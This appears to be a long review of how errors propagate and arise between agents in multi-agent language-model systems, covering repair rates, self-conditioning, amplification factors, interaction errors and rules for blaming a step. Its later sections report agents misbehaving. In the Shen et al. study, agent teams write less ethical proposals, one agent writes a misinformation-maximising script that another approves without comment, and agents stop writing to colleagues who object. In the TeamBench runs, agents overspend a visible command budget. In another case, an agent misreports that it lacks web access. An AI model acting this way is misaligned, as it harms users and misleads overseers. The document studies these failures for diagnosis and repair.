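| Wrong outputs | 287 | 228 |

The error rate therefore fell from 17.9% to 13.6% and then to 10.8%. Someone who mistook the shares of all items for conditional rates would use *r* = 4.8% for the executors and predict a drop from 17.9% to only 17.5%.

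The choice of denominator also changes how the models compare. If each planner's errors were spread evenly over the combinations it took part in, Claude as executor repaired about 49% of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. Barrak reports a higher rate for GPT-4o (2.28%) than for Gemini (1.27%) and concludes that Gemini is a weak corrector. But Gemini as executor was never paired with GPT-4o as planner, so it received only errors made by Claude and by Gemini itself. Those errors were few and probably concentrated on the hardest questions.

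### Where the blame algorithm goes wrong

Barrak's algorithm attributes each wrong final answer to one role by comparing each step's answer with the correct one. If the executor was right and the critic was wrong, it attributes the error to the critic. If the planner was right, the executor was wrong, and the critic did not correct the answer, it attributes the error to the executor. It attributes all other errors to the planner.

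In the remaining cases, all three steps were wrong, and the algorithm treats the executor's and critic's errors as carried over from the planner. Suppose the correct answer is B. The planner misreads the question and chooses C. The executor works from scratch instead of using the plan, makes an arithmetic mistake and chooses D, which the critic accepts. The algorithm attributes the failure to the planner, even though a correct plan would not have prevented it.

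This affects most of the results. On AGIEval the critics spoiled 19 answers and the executors 11, so the algorithm must have attributed at least 198 of the 228 failures, or 87%, to the planner. Barrak concludes that the planner's error rate is the strongest predictor of failure. Some of the 198 errors surely did travel from the planner. But GPT-4o alone got 56% of the same questions wrong, so as an executor it would probably have missed many of them even if the planner had made no error.

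The algorithm can also err in the other direction. If the executor corrects the planner's C to B and the critic then changes it back to C, the algorithm blames only the critic, even though the critic had the planner's answer in its input and may have been misled by it.

Comparing the planner's and executor's wrong answers would help a little in telling whether the executor copied the planner's mistake. Different answers suggest that each made its own mistake. Identical answers suggest copying, but two runs of the same model can also make the same mistake independently.

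### When clean inputs still lead to errors

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results. It used a chain of models to clean up human peer reviews of scientific papers. On one path through the chain, a model sorts each comment by topic. If the paper's author disputes the comment, another model then decides who was right, relying on a senior reviewer's summary. Human annotators checked the results for 50 papers, weighting each entry by the length of the review.

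The decisions about disputes were wrong 31.41% of the time when the upstream sorting was right and 47.45% of the time when it was not, a difference of 16.04 percentage points. But only 15.73% of the wrong decisions followed imperfect sorting, because the sorting was right for 89% of the material. If perfect sorting lowered the error rate on the other 11% to 31.41%, the overall error rate would fall only from 33.2% to 31.4%.

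On a second path, which dealt with disputes between reviewers, entries with imperfect upstream output accounted for just 3.17% of the errors. There were two such entries, too few for a separate error rate.

So most errors seem to come from upstream in Barrak's pipeline and from the final step in the one by Deng and colleagues. The recurrence can produce either result. The share of wrong outputs that had wrong inputs is

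*e*(1 − *r*) / [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*]

This is 276 out of 287, or 96%, for Barrak's executors and 15.7% for the disputed reviews. The two also differ in failure to repair, but the gap is mainly due to *h*, which is 0.6% for the executors and 31.4% for the reviews.

*h* differs so much because the tasks differ. All of Barrak's agents answer the same question, so an executor that receives the right answer only has to keep it. By contrast, knowing that a comment is about a paper's experiments is not enough to decide whether the reviewer or the author was right. That decision is hard in itself. For rejected papers, the system agreed with the human annotators only 50% of the time.

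Neither study shows how many errors the upstream step caused. Barrak's executors received correct inputs on questions the planner could answer. Those questions were presumably easier, which partly explains the executors' low harm rate. Deng and colleagues raise a similar concern about their 16-point difference, since papers with ambiguous comments are probably harder to sort and to judge. Their system got every decision right for 48% of the papers and every decision wrong for 18%, which suggests that the papers vary greatly in difficulty.

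To compare the two results directly, researchers would have to give the downstream step both a correct and an incorrect version of the upstream output for the same item. Because the item's difficulty would be the same in both cases, the difference in error rates would measure only propagation. *MemDoctor* made this kind of comparison by planting errors, and found that a distorted record raised the failure rate by 43 points overall. In 97% of the wrong answers, the agent cited the distorted record.

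### A model misled by its own history

Errors can also propagate within a single model, because a model that works over many turns usually sees its earlier outputs, including the wrong ones. If it never repairs a mistake and each step has the same probability *p* of being correct, its chance of finishing *t* steps without error is *p<sup>t</sup>*. This is the recurrence with *r* = 0 and *h* = 1 − *p*. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half after 69 steps.

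In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy per step does not stay constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

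To test whether long inputs explained the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did. The researchers call this self-conditioning.

A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The additional errors were therefore new, and the model made them even though it had been given the dictionary and the right word. An earlier mistake can thus do harm by raising *h* for the steps that follow, even when it passes on no false value. An investigator who follows only the flow of data would see no connection between the earlier mistake and the later errors.

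Larger models were no less susceptible to self-conditioning, and asking a model to verify its answers did not fully prevent it. Removing earlier turns from the input helped. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even with a history of only wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes models less likely to continue the pattern in their input, and they noticed that the reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Leading models now generally reason before they answer, so the effect should matter most where a developer uses a faster model without reasoning for a repetitive part of the work.

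### What amplification factors measure

Agents that read one another's messages can reinforce an error in a way that a one-way pipeline cannot. In the model of Xie and colleagues, an agent that holds a false claim has probability *β* per round of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and probability *δ* of dropping it. A small error initially grows if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*, where the matrix *A* records which agents read which, and *ρ*(*A*) is its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back on themselves.

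In a strictly one-way chain, *ρ*(*A*) is zero. An error can still travel from one end to the other, but it cannot return and gain strength. In a team of five agents that all read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025 for such decentralised teams, which makes *βρ*(*A*) 1.48, far above *δ*. The fitted *δ* was at most 0.025 in all four arrangements they tested, so agents that had adopted a planted falsehood almost never dropped it.

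In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. They report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and teams with a central coordinator 4.4 times.

The figure of 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor, an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures create, based on the text in the run logs. It does not mean that such teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. Kim and colleagues define a separate "task-level" factor as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the average success rates, it is 63.0/53.4 = 1.18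 for independent agents and slightly below 1 for decentralised teams.

The task-level and trace-level factors are easy to mix up. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if agents' errors are independent, the task-level factor, a ratio of failure probabilities, cannot exceed the number of agents. It then cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside that result, although both are trace-level factors.

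The trace-level factor also did little to explain which systems succeeded. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, it had no significant effect of its own (*p* = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate had a *p*-value of 0.022, but was not significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. The data could hardly show whether the factor matters, because each type of system had the same value for all benchmarks, leaving only five values to compare. The researchers attribute the differences in performance mainly to efficiency and overhead.

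In their direct counts of factual errors, teams whose agents or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents on average, while independent agents, whose answers a program only joined together, made 4.6% more. Checking did not help with every kind of error. The rate of accumulated numerical errors, such as those from repeated rounding or unit conversion, was 18.3% in centralised and decentralised teams, compared with 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents. It rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams, where agents exchange messages directly as well as through a coordinator, because rounding errors spread between agents.

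## Errors that arise only between components

A propagated error starts from a wrong output, but some failures occur without one. In the currency example, the analyst subtracts dollars from euros and gets a margin of 17.5% instead of 25%, yet an engineer who checks every component against its contract will find nothing to repair.

### The definition and its limits

An interaction error, in the strict sense, occurs when every component meets its contract and the material from outside is sound and sufficient, but the joint result fails. More formally, let component *i* receive *x<sub>i</sub>* and return *y<sub>i</sub>*, and let *K<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) be the set of outputs that its contract allows for that input. In an interaction error, every *y<sub>i</sub>* belongs to *K<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), but the system's own contract does not allow the final result.

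"Sufficient" here refers to the input to the whole system. The analyst's input lacked the currencies, but the filing stated them, so they were lost inside the chain. If the filing had omitted them, the error would be inherited.

An investigator can apply the definition by asking whether the failure would remain if every component had kept to its contract. Suppose the message format has a currency field and the costs extractor leaves it blank. The analyst makes the same error as before, but now the extractor has broken its contract. A faulty message like this is an introduced error, even though the harm appears only at the receiving end.

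Two independent mistakes that happen to coincide also fail the test. If the revenue extractor misreads 400 as 440, and a checker with orders to compare the figure with the filing skips the comparison, the user gets a wrong margin that neither mistake would have produced alone. Each mistake still breaks a contract, and repairing either one prevents the failure. (In statistics, "interaction" has a looser meaning, a combined effect that differs from the sum of the separate ones, and coinciding mistakes can have that.)

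The idea comes from safety engineering. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson distinguished accidents caused by failed components from accidents that arise in the interactions among components, which engineers now often call component interaction accidents. Her examples are the Ariane 5 rocket, lost on its first flight, and the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft. In both cases the components met their specified requirements, but their behaviour caused the system as a whole to fail.

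Leveson took the name "system accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who meant something slightly different by it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow concentrated on failures that combine in unexpected ways, while accidents can also come from components that have not failed. Only accidents without component failures correspond to interaction errors in the strict sense.

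Many labels for problems between agents are even broader. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, coded 242 runs from the "inter-agent misalignment" category of MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures. They found only 39 in which an agent had clearly failed to account for what a partner knew or intended.

### Different situations that look the same

*Global Coherence* (Heng, October 2026, revised November 2026) offers the most developed theory of errors that arise only between components. It describes two mechanisms. In the first, situations that call for different actions look identical to whoever has to act.

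Let *x* be a possible state of the world, Ω(*x*) what the decision maker observes in that state, and *C*(*x*) the set of actions valid in that state. Heng's theorem concerns policies that choose an action from the observation alone. Some such policy chooses a valid action in every state if and only if, for each observation *y*, all the states that produce *y* have at least one valid action in common.

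Suppose a policy is always valid. When it observes *y*, it takes the same action in every state that produces *y*, so that action must be valid in all of them. Conversely, if the states behind each observation share a valid action, a policy that picks the shared action is always valid.

Choosing at random helps only a little. Suppose *k* states look the same to a policy and no action is valid in more than one of them. If the policy chooses at random, its action probabilities are the same in all *k* states. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>k</sub>* be its chances of success in each state. Since the valid actions don't overlap, these chances add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/*k*.

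The analyst who reads revenue of "400" and costs of "330" cannot tell which currency the costs are in. If both numbers are in euros, the margin is 17.5%, but if the costs are in dollars, it is 25%. No method of calculation can guarantee better than a one-in-two chance of being right, or one in three if the costs might also be in pounds.

The limit disappears if the analyst may answer that the currencies are missing, because that answer is valid in every case. More generally, Heng notes that a cautious action valid in all the look-alike states removes the impossibility. Whether missing information makes an error unavoidable therefore depends partly on which outputs the contract allows.

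Heng also proves that if two states look the same to the whole team, the agents cannot tell them apart by talking among themselves. Each message depends only on what the agents observed at the start and on earlier messages, so the entire conversation will be the same in both states. In the currency example, though, the team as a whole could tell the states apart, because the costs extractor had read the word "dollars" and the analyst could have asked about the currency. Heng classes such cases as failures of protocol rather than true impossibilities.

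To test the theorem, Heng built 40 tasks around a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting. The model, GPT-6 Sol, had to name the version currently in force. It solved all 40 tasks when the last event was visible. When that event was hidden, three versions were possible, so guessing would succeed on about 13 of the 40.

| Condition with the last event hidden | Correct |
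|---|---|
| Low, medium and high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier working together | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that could not reveal the event | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that could reveal it | 40 of 40 |
| One added sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 |

None of the scores from 12 to 17 was significantly better than chance. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, where guessing would get about 27 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 to 21 right without the missing fact and Claude Haiku 5.5 got 0 to 6. Haiku did worse than chance because it usually assumed the hidden event had changed nothing, and in these tasks the event always changed something.

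Forty tasks are enough to distinguish a result of 17 from a result of 40. But by the strict definition these failures are inherited errors, not interaction errors, because a single agent fails in the same way and the missing event was absent from everything the system received. The experiment isolates a kind of missing information that reasoning can't recover. Such a failure becomes an interaction error when the chain itself loses the information by splitting or compressing input that arrived complete.

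### Pieces that agree in pairs

Heng's second mechanism can occur even when no information is missing. Suppose three agents each choose between two file formats. The first and second must use the same format, the second and third must use the same format, and the first and third must use different ones. The agents can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three. A reviewer who checks only whether each pair can satisfy its own rule will approve every pair. The agents would find the conflict if they compared the formats they had chosen.

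Checking pairs of agents for conflicts is enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree. Heng applies this classical result from database theory to agents. A planner, a coder and a tester in a row form a tree, and so does a team in which everyone reconciles only with a coordinator who holds the shared information. Three teams that each share an interface with the other two form a loop. With loops, checking groups of any fixed size can miss conflicts, because some sets of rules pass every check on groups of that size and still conflict as a whole.

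Heng's main illustration is a steel beam. A design agent records its length as 1 m, or 1,000 mm. A fabrication agent converts this to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which gives 40 inches. A cost agent correctly converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016 m. Each conversion looks plausible on its own. The discrepancy appears only when someone traces the length through all three agents and compares the result with the original, and a triangle of agents needs only one such comparison.

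This example does not quite fit the definition either, because the fabrication agent introduced the error by wrongly dividing by 25, and the loop only exposes it. It would fit if the contract tolerated errors of up to 2%. All three agents would then comply, yet the beam's length would grow by 1.6% with every lap and reach 1.083 m after five.

Organisations that describe the same subject with different formal vocabularies use "same as" links to connect them. A chain of these links can lead from one entry through other vocabularies to a different entry in the first, which implies that two distinct things are identical. These collisions cannot be detected by checking any single pair of vocabularies. In a study of merged vocabularies, Heng found them in 23 of 45 networks in public results from automatic matching systems between 2018 and 2024.

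Heng made 40 tasks from real conflicts of this kind. When one agent saw all the candidate links, it left no collisions. When separate calls to the same model each handled one pair of vocabularies and a program merged the results, 9 of the 40 merges (22.5%, 95% confidence interval 12% to 38%) contained a hidden collision. Checking pairs caught none of the nine, while checking the whole network caught them all. However, the agents removed 47 links to resolve the nine conflicts, and a measure of accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

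A chain of true "same as" links can only join identical things, so if two entries on a chain really are distinct, at least one link between them is false and some agent accepted it. Whether this was an introduced error depends on the agent's contract. If the contract was to accept only true links, the agent broke it. If the contract was to accept the links supported by the two vocabularies the agent was given, every agent may have complied, and the collision is an interaction error. Many of the links were probably poor. In the 2025 networks, 41.7% of the links on such chains were missing from a curated reference list, compared with 27.0% of other links.

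Agents can overspend a shared budget even when all their information is correct. If two agents share ten units and have spent none, either can spend six and stay within the budget, but if both do, they spend twelve. Neither catches the error because each checks only its own spending, not the total.

An error can also arise when a fact changes after a component reads it but before the component acts on it. If another component makes the change, every step can be correct at the moment it happens. Heng tested this kind of error in τ²-bench Telecom, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which the customer operates the phone and an assistant operates the carrier's systems. In ten episodes, Heng deliberately changed a fact after the assistant had read it but before it acted. Ordinary policy checks, which look only at the current state, let the assistant act on the old figure all ten times.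 A harness that recorded what the assistant had read, and checked that it was still current, prevented all ten errors. Because the changes were injected, the result does not indicate how often they happen in practice.

### Is it always the designer's mistake?

One objection to the concept is that an interaction error is just an error introduced by the designer, since somebody always wrote the contracts. In the currency example, a person chose the message format that left out the currencies. Leveson would largely agree with this view, since she locates the fault in the system's design, including how designers allocate functions to components.

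The objection is right about any system whose boundary includes the designer. The label is still useful, though, because the engineer has to decide what to change. Adding a currency field would fix the currency error, but replacing the extractor or testing it more thoroughly would not.

Even if the designer is to blame, ordinary care might not have been enough to prevent the error. Leveson argues that growing complexity makes it hard for designers to consider all the states a system can reach. Heng's result on loops means that a designer could review every pair of contracts, find each pair consistent, and still miss a conflict.

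One of Heng's own experiments went wrong in this way. In a first round of 27 runs, a guard meant to enforce a budget made no difference. The task generator set limits between 15 and 30, the grader used a fixed limit of 20, and the guard counted entries in a separate ledger that the task already limited. Each part seems to have worked as written, but they were measuring different things. As the objection predicts, the mistake was Heng's, but inspecting the guard alone would not have exposed it.

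The objection is stronger when a language model writes the contracts. An orchestrator that divides a job among workers also decides what each worker must deliver, and this division is an output with its own contract. If the user's brief sets a price ceiling and the orchestrator omits it from the subtasks, the error is the orchestrator's and not an interaction error, even though the workers followed their narrower instructions.

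### Should a competent agent have noticed?

The other objection is that good components do more than their instructions require. A competent analyst would notice that the figures had no currency and ask about it, so perhaps the apparent interaction error is the analyst's mistake.

This objection fails for the merged vocabularies. The same model removed every conflict when its input included all the links, so it was capable of the task. The agents that handled one pair each lacked the information to detect the conflict.

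It is more convincing when applied to a case from *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026). A configuration agent passes on a verified container image, the packaged program that a team intends to run, while a security agent specifies a different one. A deployment agent receives both messages and writes a complete, valid deployment file with the wrong image. The deployment agent could see that its inputs disagreed, so choosing one without comment was an error, as it was for the extractor with two conflicting filings.

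Mazumder and colleagues tested four fairly small models and found that agents lost information more often where several branches met than in a simple chain. They also found that the arrangement of the team explained 7% to 40% of the variation in how far marked information travelled. An arrangement can therefore make introduced errors more common without producing interaction errors.

Heng's budget experiment used TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier have different permissions. The task allowed each team 20 command runs in total. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all 5 runs, using 57 to 72 commands each time. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but teams still exceeded the limit in 4 of 5 runs. When the harness blocked the 21st command, the limit held in all 5 runs.

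Heng concludes that a shared limit needs an owner and that showing everyone the number is not enough. The evidence is thin because each condition had only five runs, and a result of 4 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The zero under enforcement was guaranteed because the harness could not allow a 21st command. The more useful finding is that the refusals did not visibly hurt the work. The average score was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also kept all five runs within the limit.

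Heng works for the company Tote AI and both designed and tested the harness. The budget and vocabulary experiments used a single model. In the study's favour, Heng fixed the tasks and predictions before scoring and reported the failed first round.

The 4 runs with a visible count may not be interaction errors. Heng's explanation is that each agent had good reasons for each command and that no agent was responsible for the limit. In a true collision, all three agents might see a count of 19 and act at the same moment, which would bring the total to 22. The median was 29, so at least three of the five runs went well past that. Unless agents issued many commands between looks at the count, at least one kept going after the count showed that the allowance had run out.

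An agent that knows the limit, sees the count and can stop is able to comply. If its contract included the team's limit, the first command it knowingly ran past the limit of 20 was an introduced error. The runs count as interaction errors only if each agent was responsible only for its own part of the work, which is an odd reading of a task about working within a budget.

Even the ordinary teams are doubtful examples. If only the executor and the verifier ran commands, as the later quotas suggest, one of them must have run at least 29 in every ordinary run. That agent exceeded the whole team's allowance by itself and could have noticed by counting its own commands. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that the excess commands arose between the agents. Heng's recommendation may still be sound, since a harness that refuses the 21st command works whether the cause is a collision between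 agents or one agent's carelessness.

### Debates and teams with private information

Two taxonomies from October 2026 contain many more cases. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is based on 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The researchers found that agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates and reached a faulty consensus in 83.4%.

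The first figure is less striking than it looks, because the sample excluded debates that recovered. A comparison with 500 successful debates, which the researchers labelled without using the outcome, is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. But a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of the failed debates and agents agreed too early in 71%, compared with 8% and 20% of the successful ones.

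Few of these failures can be interaction errors in the strict sense. All the agents answer the same question, and the group normally adopts an answer that one of them gave, so a wrong group answer requires at least one wrong agent. The taxonomy mostly describes how the group comes to adopt a wrong answer or lose a right one. Across the datasets, the group suppressed a correct minority answer in 13.5% of cases, while a correct minority changed the outcome in 5.8%.

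There may be an exception when the evidence is divided among the agents, because each might give the best answer its own share supports and all of them might still be wrong. The fix would then be more evidence, and the results are at least consistent with this. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, access to retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly improve it.

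In the other taxonomy, evidence is normally divided among the agents. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials and worked for a different person or organisation. They identified 20 kinds of failure. The table sorts five of their cases by the strict definition.

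| What happened | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| An agent delegates a purchase and leaves out the client's price ceiling | Introduced by the delegating agent |
| An agent with web access reports that it has none, and its team gives up | Introduced by that agent, then propagated |
| A lead agent calls an expert report "not provided" without asking the listed colleague who holds it | Introduced by the lead |
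| A lead files its memo while the holder of the expert report is still waiting for another colleague | Interaction, unless the lead had to wait for every reply |
| A buyer and a seller sign matching contracts that leave possible gains unused | Interaction, if the system's task was to find the best joint deal |

In the fourth case, from a legal task, the lead asked a financial analyst and a technical specialist for help. The specialist asked the analyst a question and waited, but the analyst replied only to the lead. The lead filed its memo after four waits, and the exchange had closed by the time the specialist tried to send its assessment. Waiting for a colleague and filing after several waits are both reasonable, and the message system gave the lead no way to distinguish a slow reply from a deadlock. Early filing became more common as teams grew, which suggests that the arrangement contributed.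 The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1, so the damage in this run was small.

The unused gains are harder to classify. Of 175 valid agreements, 73 left both sides with less than they could have had together. Both agents may have followed their instructions, and neither could see the other's priorities. In at least one negotiation, however, the seller made an ordinary introduced error by accepting the first offer when its own files listed a term that would have earned its client more. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automatic labelling and make claims about which failures occur, not how often, so the share of true interaction errors among their runs is unknown.

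### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved team

The joint result can also be unethical. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business proposal in a situation based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender or a system for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis.

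Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, a language model graded the proposals against principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, and the teams' ethics scores were 0.48 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

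A comparison like this is good evidence that the arrangement matters, because the model is the same on both sides, but it does not show that every agent met its contract. Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what went wrong, and the cases they describe are of different kinds.

In some cases, a manager divided the work into written subtasks that did not include the ethical constraints. If the manager's job included passing the constraints on, it introduced the error. The failure is an interaction error if no component had that job and the agent preparing financial projections could not see what the projections were for.

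In the news task, one agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced method but approved the script without mentioning that the two conflicted. Both agents had what they needed to do better, so each introduced an error.

In the consultancy, some agents raised objections by email. Other agents ignored the objectors and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that assembled the proposal heard mainly from agents willing to continue. To that agent, the plan could look much as it would have if no one had objected. This only partly resembles Heng's first mechanism, because the plan itself was still available to read.

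That difference may explain why a newer model helped here. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy task and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, in GPT-4.1's case because its single agents also scored poorly. But in Heng's hidden-event tasks, neither more reasoning nor a different model supplied the missing fact. A more capable or better-trained agent can respond to a problem it can see, but it won't always do so. In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 0.14.

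## Which step counts as the cause of a failure

When several components could each have prevented a failure, an engineer may still want to name one step as the cause, either to decide what to repair first or to score a tool that looks for causes automatically. Researchers use at least four rules to choose that step, and the rules can lead to different choices for the same run, even when everyone agrees on what happened.

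Suppose a user asks for the profit margin of Northfield Holdings in its 2025 financial year, and mentions that the year ended in June. The run has four steps:

1. A planner writes in the plan that the financial year ended in December.
2. A searcher follows the plan, collects the figures for January to December and reports a margin of 18%. The right answer is 25%.
3. A checker, whose contract is to compare the plan and the result with the user's question, approves the answer.
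4. The harness sends it.

The planner introduced an error, the searcher carried it, and the checker introduced a second error by not doing its job.

### Four rules for picking a step

Wang and colleagues look for the "earliest candidate fault whose consequences reach the final failure". They give this origin rule only in words, but it amounts to

*t*<sub>origin</sub> = min {*t* : step *t* contains a fault whose consequences reach the failure}

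The false date in the plan is such a fault, so the rule picks step 1.

A rescue rule comes from the paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025). Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and call the resulting run *τ*<sup>(*t*)</sup>. The mistake is a decisive error if the original run failed and the new one succeeds. If there are several, the rule takes the earliest:

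*t*<sub>rescue</sub> = min {*t* : *Z*(*τ*<sup>(*t*)</sup>) = 0}

If the plan had contained the right date, the searcher would have collected the right figures, so step 1 again counts as the cause. A correct decision by the checker would also have prevented the failure, but that step came later.

Chen and colleagues use an inevitability rule for TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs. Let *τ*<sub>≤*t*</sub> be the run up to and including step *t*. The rule picks the earliest step after which every feasible continuation *c* ends in failure:

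*t*<sub>inevitable</sub> = min {*t* : *Z*(*τ*<sub>≤*t*</sub> + *c*) = 1 for every feasible *c*}

They add that if a later component is explicitly responsible for catching a mistake, the run counts as recoverable until that component misses it. Under this rule, the cause of the Northfield failure is step 3, where the checker missed the mistake.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes a last-chance rule. Keep everything before step *t* fixed, let the same model decide again at step *t*, and let the run continue from there, many times over. If *q*(*t*) is the probability that such a rerun fails, then

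*t*<sub>last</sub> = max {*t* : *q*(*t*) < 1}

In practice, this means the latest step whose measured effect is clearly above zero. Step 4 is ordinary code that would send the same answer again. The rule therefore picks the checker, as long as the checker sometimes rejects the answer when rerun.

| Rule | Step it picks | Repair it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1, the planner | Make the planner give a source for each assumption |
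| Rescue | 1, the planner | Correct the plan before anybody acts on it |
| Inevitability, with duties | 3, the checker | Make the checker compare the dates explicitly |
| Last chance | 3, the checker, if it ever rejects the answer | Strengthen the last control that can still stop the answer |

An example with invented probabilities shows how much a single label leaves out. Suppose the planner gets the date wrong in 40% of runs, the searcher detects a wrong date 10% of the time, and the checker detects one 30% of the time. If the system recovers whenever either one detects the error, the failure rate is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 25.2%. The chance of success starts at 74.8%, drops to 37% once the plan contains the wrong date, to 30% once the searcher has missed it, and to zero when the checker approves. The planner's mistake lowered the chance of success by 38 percentage points, and the checker's lowered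 it by 30.

Because the failure rate is a product, halving the planner's error rate would prevent as many failures as halving the checker's miss rate. The better repair depends on the resources each would require and on which other errors a better checker would catch, and none of the rules includes either factor.

### Where the rules run into trouble

If "feasible" means possible for the components as they are, the inevitability formula and the last-chance rule always pick the same step. Failure becomes inevitable at the step that removes the last chance of success, and this is also the last step at which deciding again could help.

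They differ because of the provision about duties. If the checker approves everything it receives, failure is certain once the searcher overlooks the date. Deciding again then helps only up to step 2, so under the last-chance rule the searcher is the cause, even though it had no duty to check. Chen and colleagues would still pick the checker. Their answer is more useful because a checker that approves everything needs repair, but it follows from the checker's contract rather than from the formula.

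"Every continuation fails" is also almost never true of a model that samples its outputs. If a model sent the final answer instead of the harness, it might catch the wrong date once in a thousand runs, so failure would not be inevitable until the answer was sent. One remedy is to count a run as failed once its chance of success falls below a threshold, but then which step counts as the cause depends on the threshold. If the checker caught only 4% of wrong dates, a threshold of 5% would make the searcher the cause, and a threshold of 1% would make it the checker.

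Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and marked the point after which no correct recovery followed. They call such errors "empirically unrecoverable", meaning only that they did not see the agent recover. They also marked the decisive error and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had made the decisive error by step 7, passed the point of no recovery by about step 12, and shown a visible sign by about step 16.

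Under the last-chance rule, a late step with a tiny effect counts as the cause ahead of an early step with a large one. In the Northfield run, rerunning from step 1 succeeds 74.8% of the time and rerunning from step 3 only 30% of the time, yet step 3 counts as the cause. Shah has a good reason for preferring late steps. Rerunning from an early step also reruns everything after it, so even if the planner always got the date wrong, a rerun from step 1 would still succeed 37% of the time, solely because of the searcher and the checker. A large effect at an early step is therefore weak evidence that the step caused the failure.

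The result of the rescue rule depends on which correction someone chooses. If correcting the plan means writing that the year ended in June, the run succeeds. If it means only deleting the false date, the searcher may still assume a calendar year, in which case the run fails and step 2 is tested next. If the corrected plan already contained the right margin, it would rescue almost any run, so the plan would be blamed even for mistakes made in other steps. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) assumes an oracle that supplies the ideal action at each step, which settles the choice in theory, but engineers don't have such an oracle.

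Which step counts as the cause also depends on how the run continues after the correction. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means every later component behaves perfectly, so correcting the first mistake in a run would make the run succeed even if that mistake was harmless. *Who Broke the System?* and *ReCast* (2026) avoid this problem by rerunning the system from the corrected step.

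The annotators of Who&When did not apply the formula strictly either. Their guidelines asked them to choose one responsible agent, the one with the most serious mistake if several had erred, and then to mark that agent's earliest mistake. An annotator who considers a failed check worse than a careless plan would mark step 3 of the Northfield run, whereas the formula gives step 1.

This may explain part of a mismatch that Wang and colleagues found when they compared their origins with the Who&When labels in 88 runs. The origin matched the labelled step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37, and came later in 11. When the origin came earlier, a plan or fact sheet usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step only acted on it. Correcting the plan would probably have rescued many of those runs, so the rescue formula might have picked the plan too.

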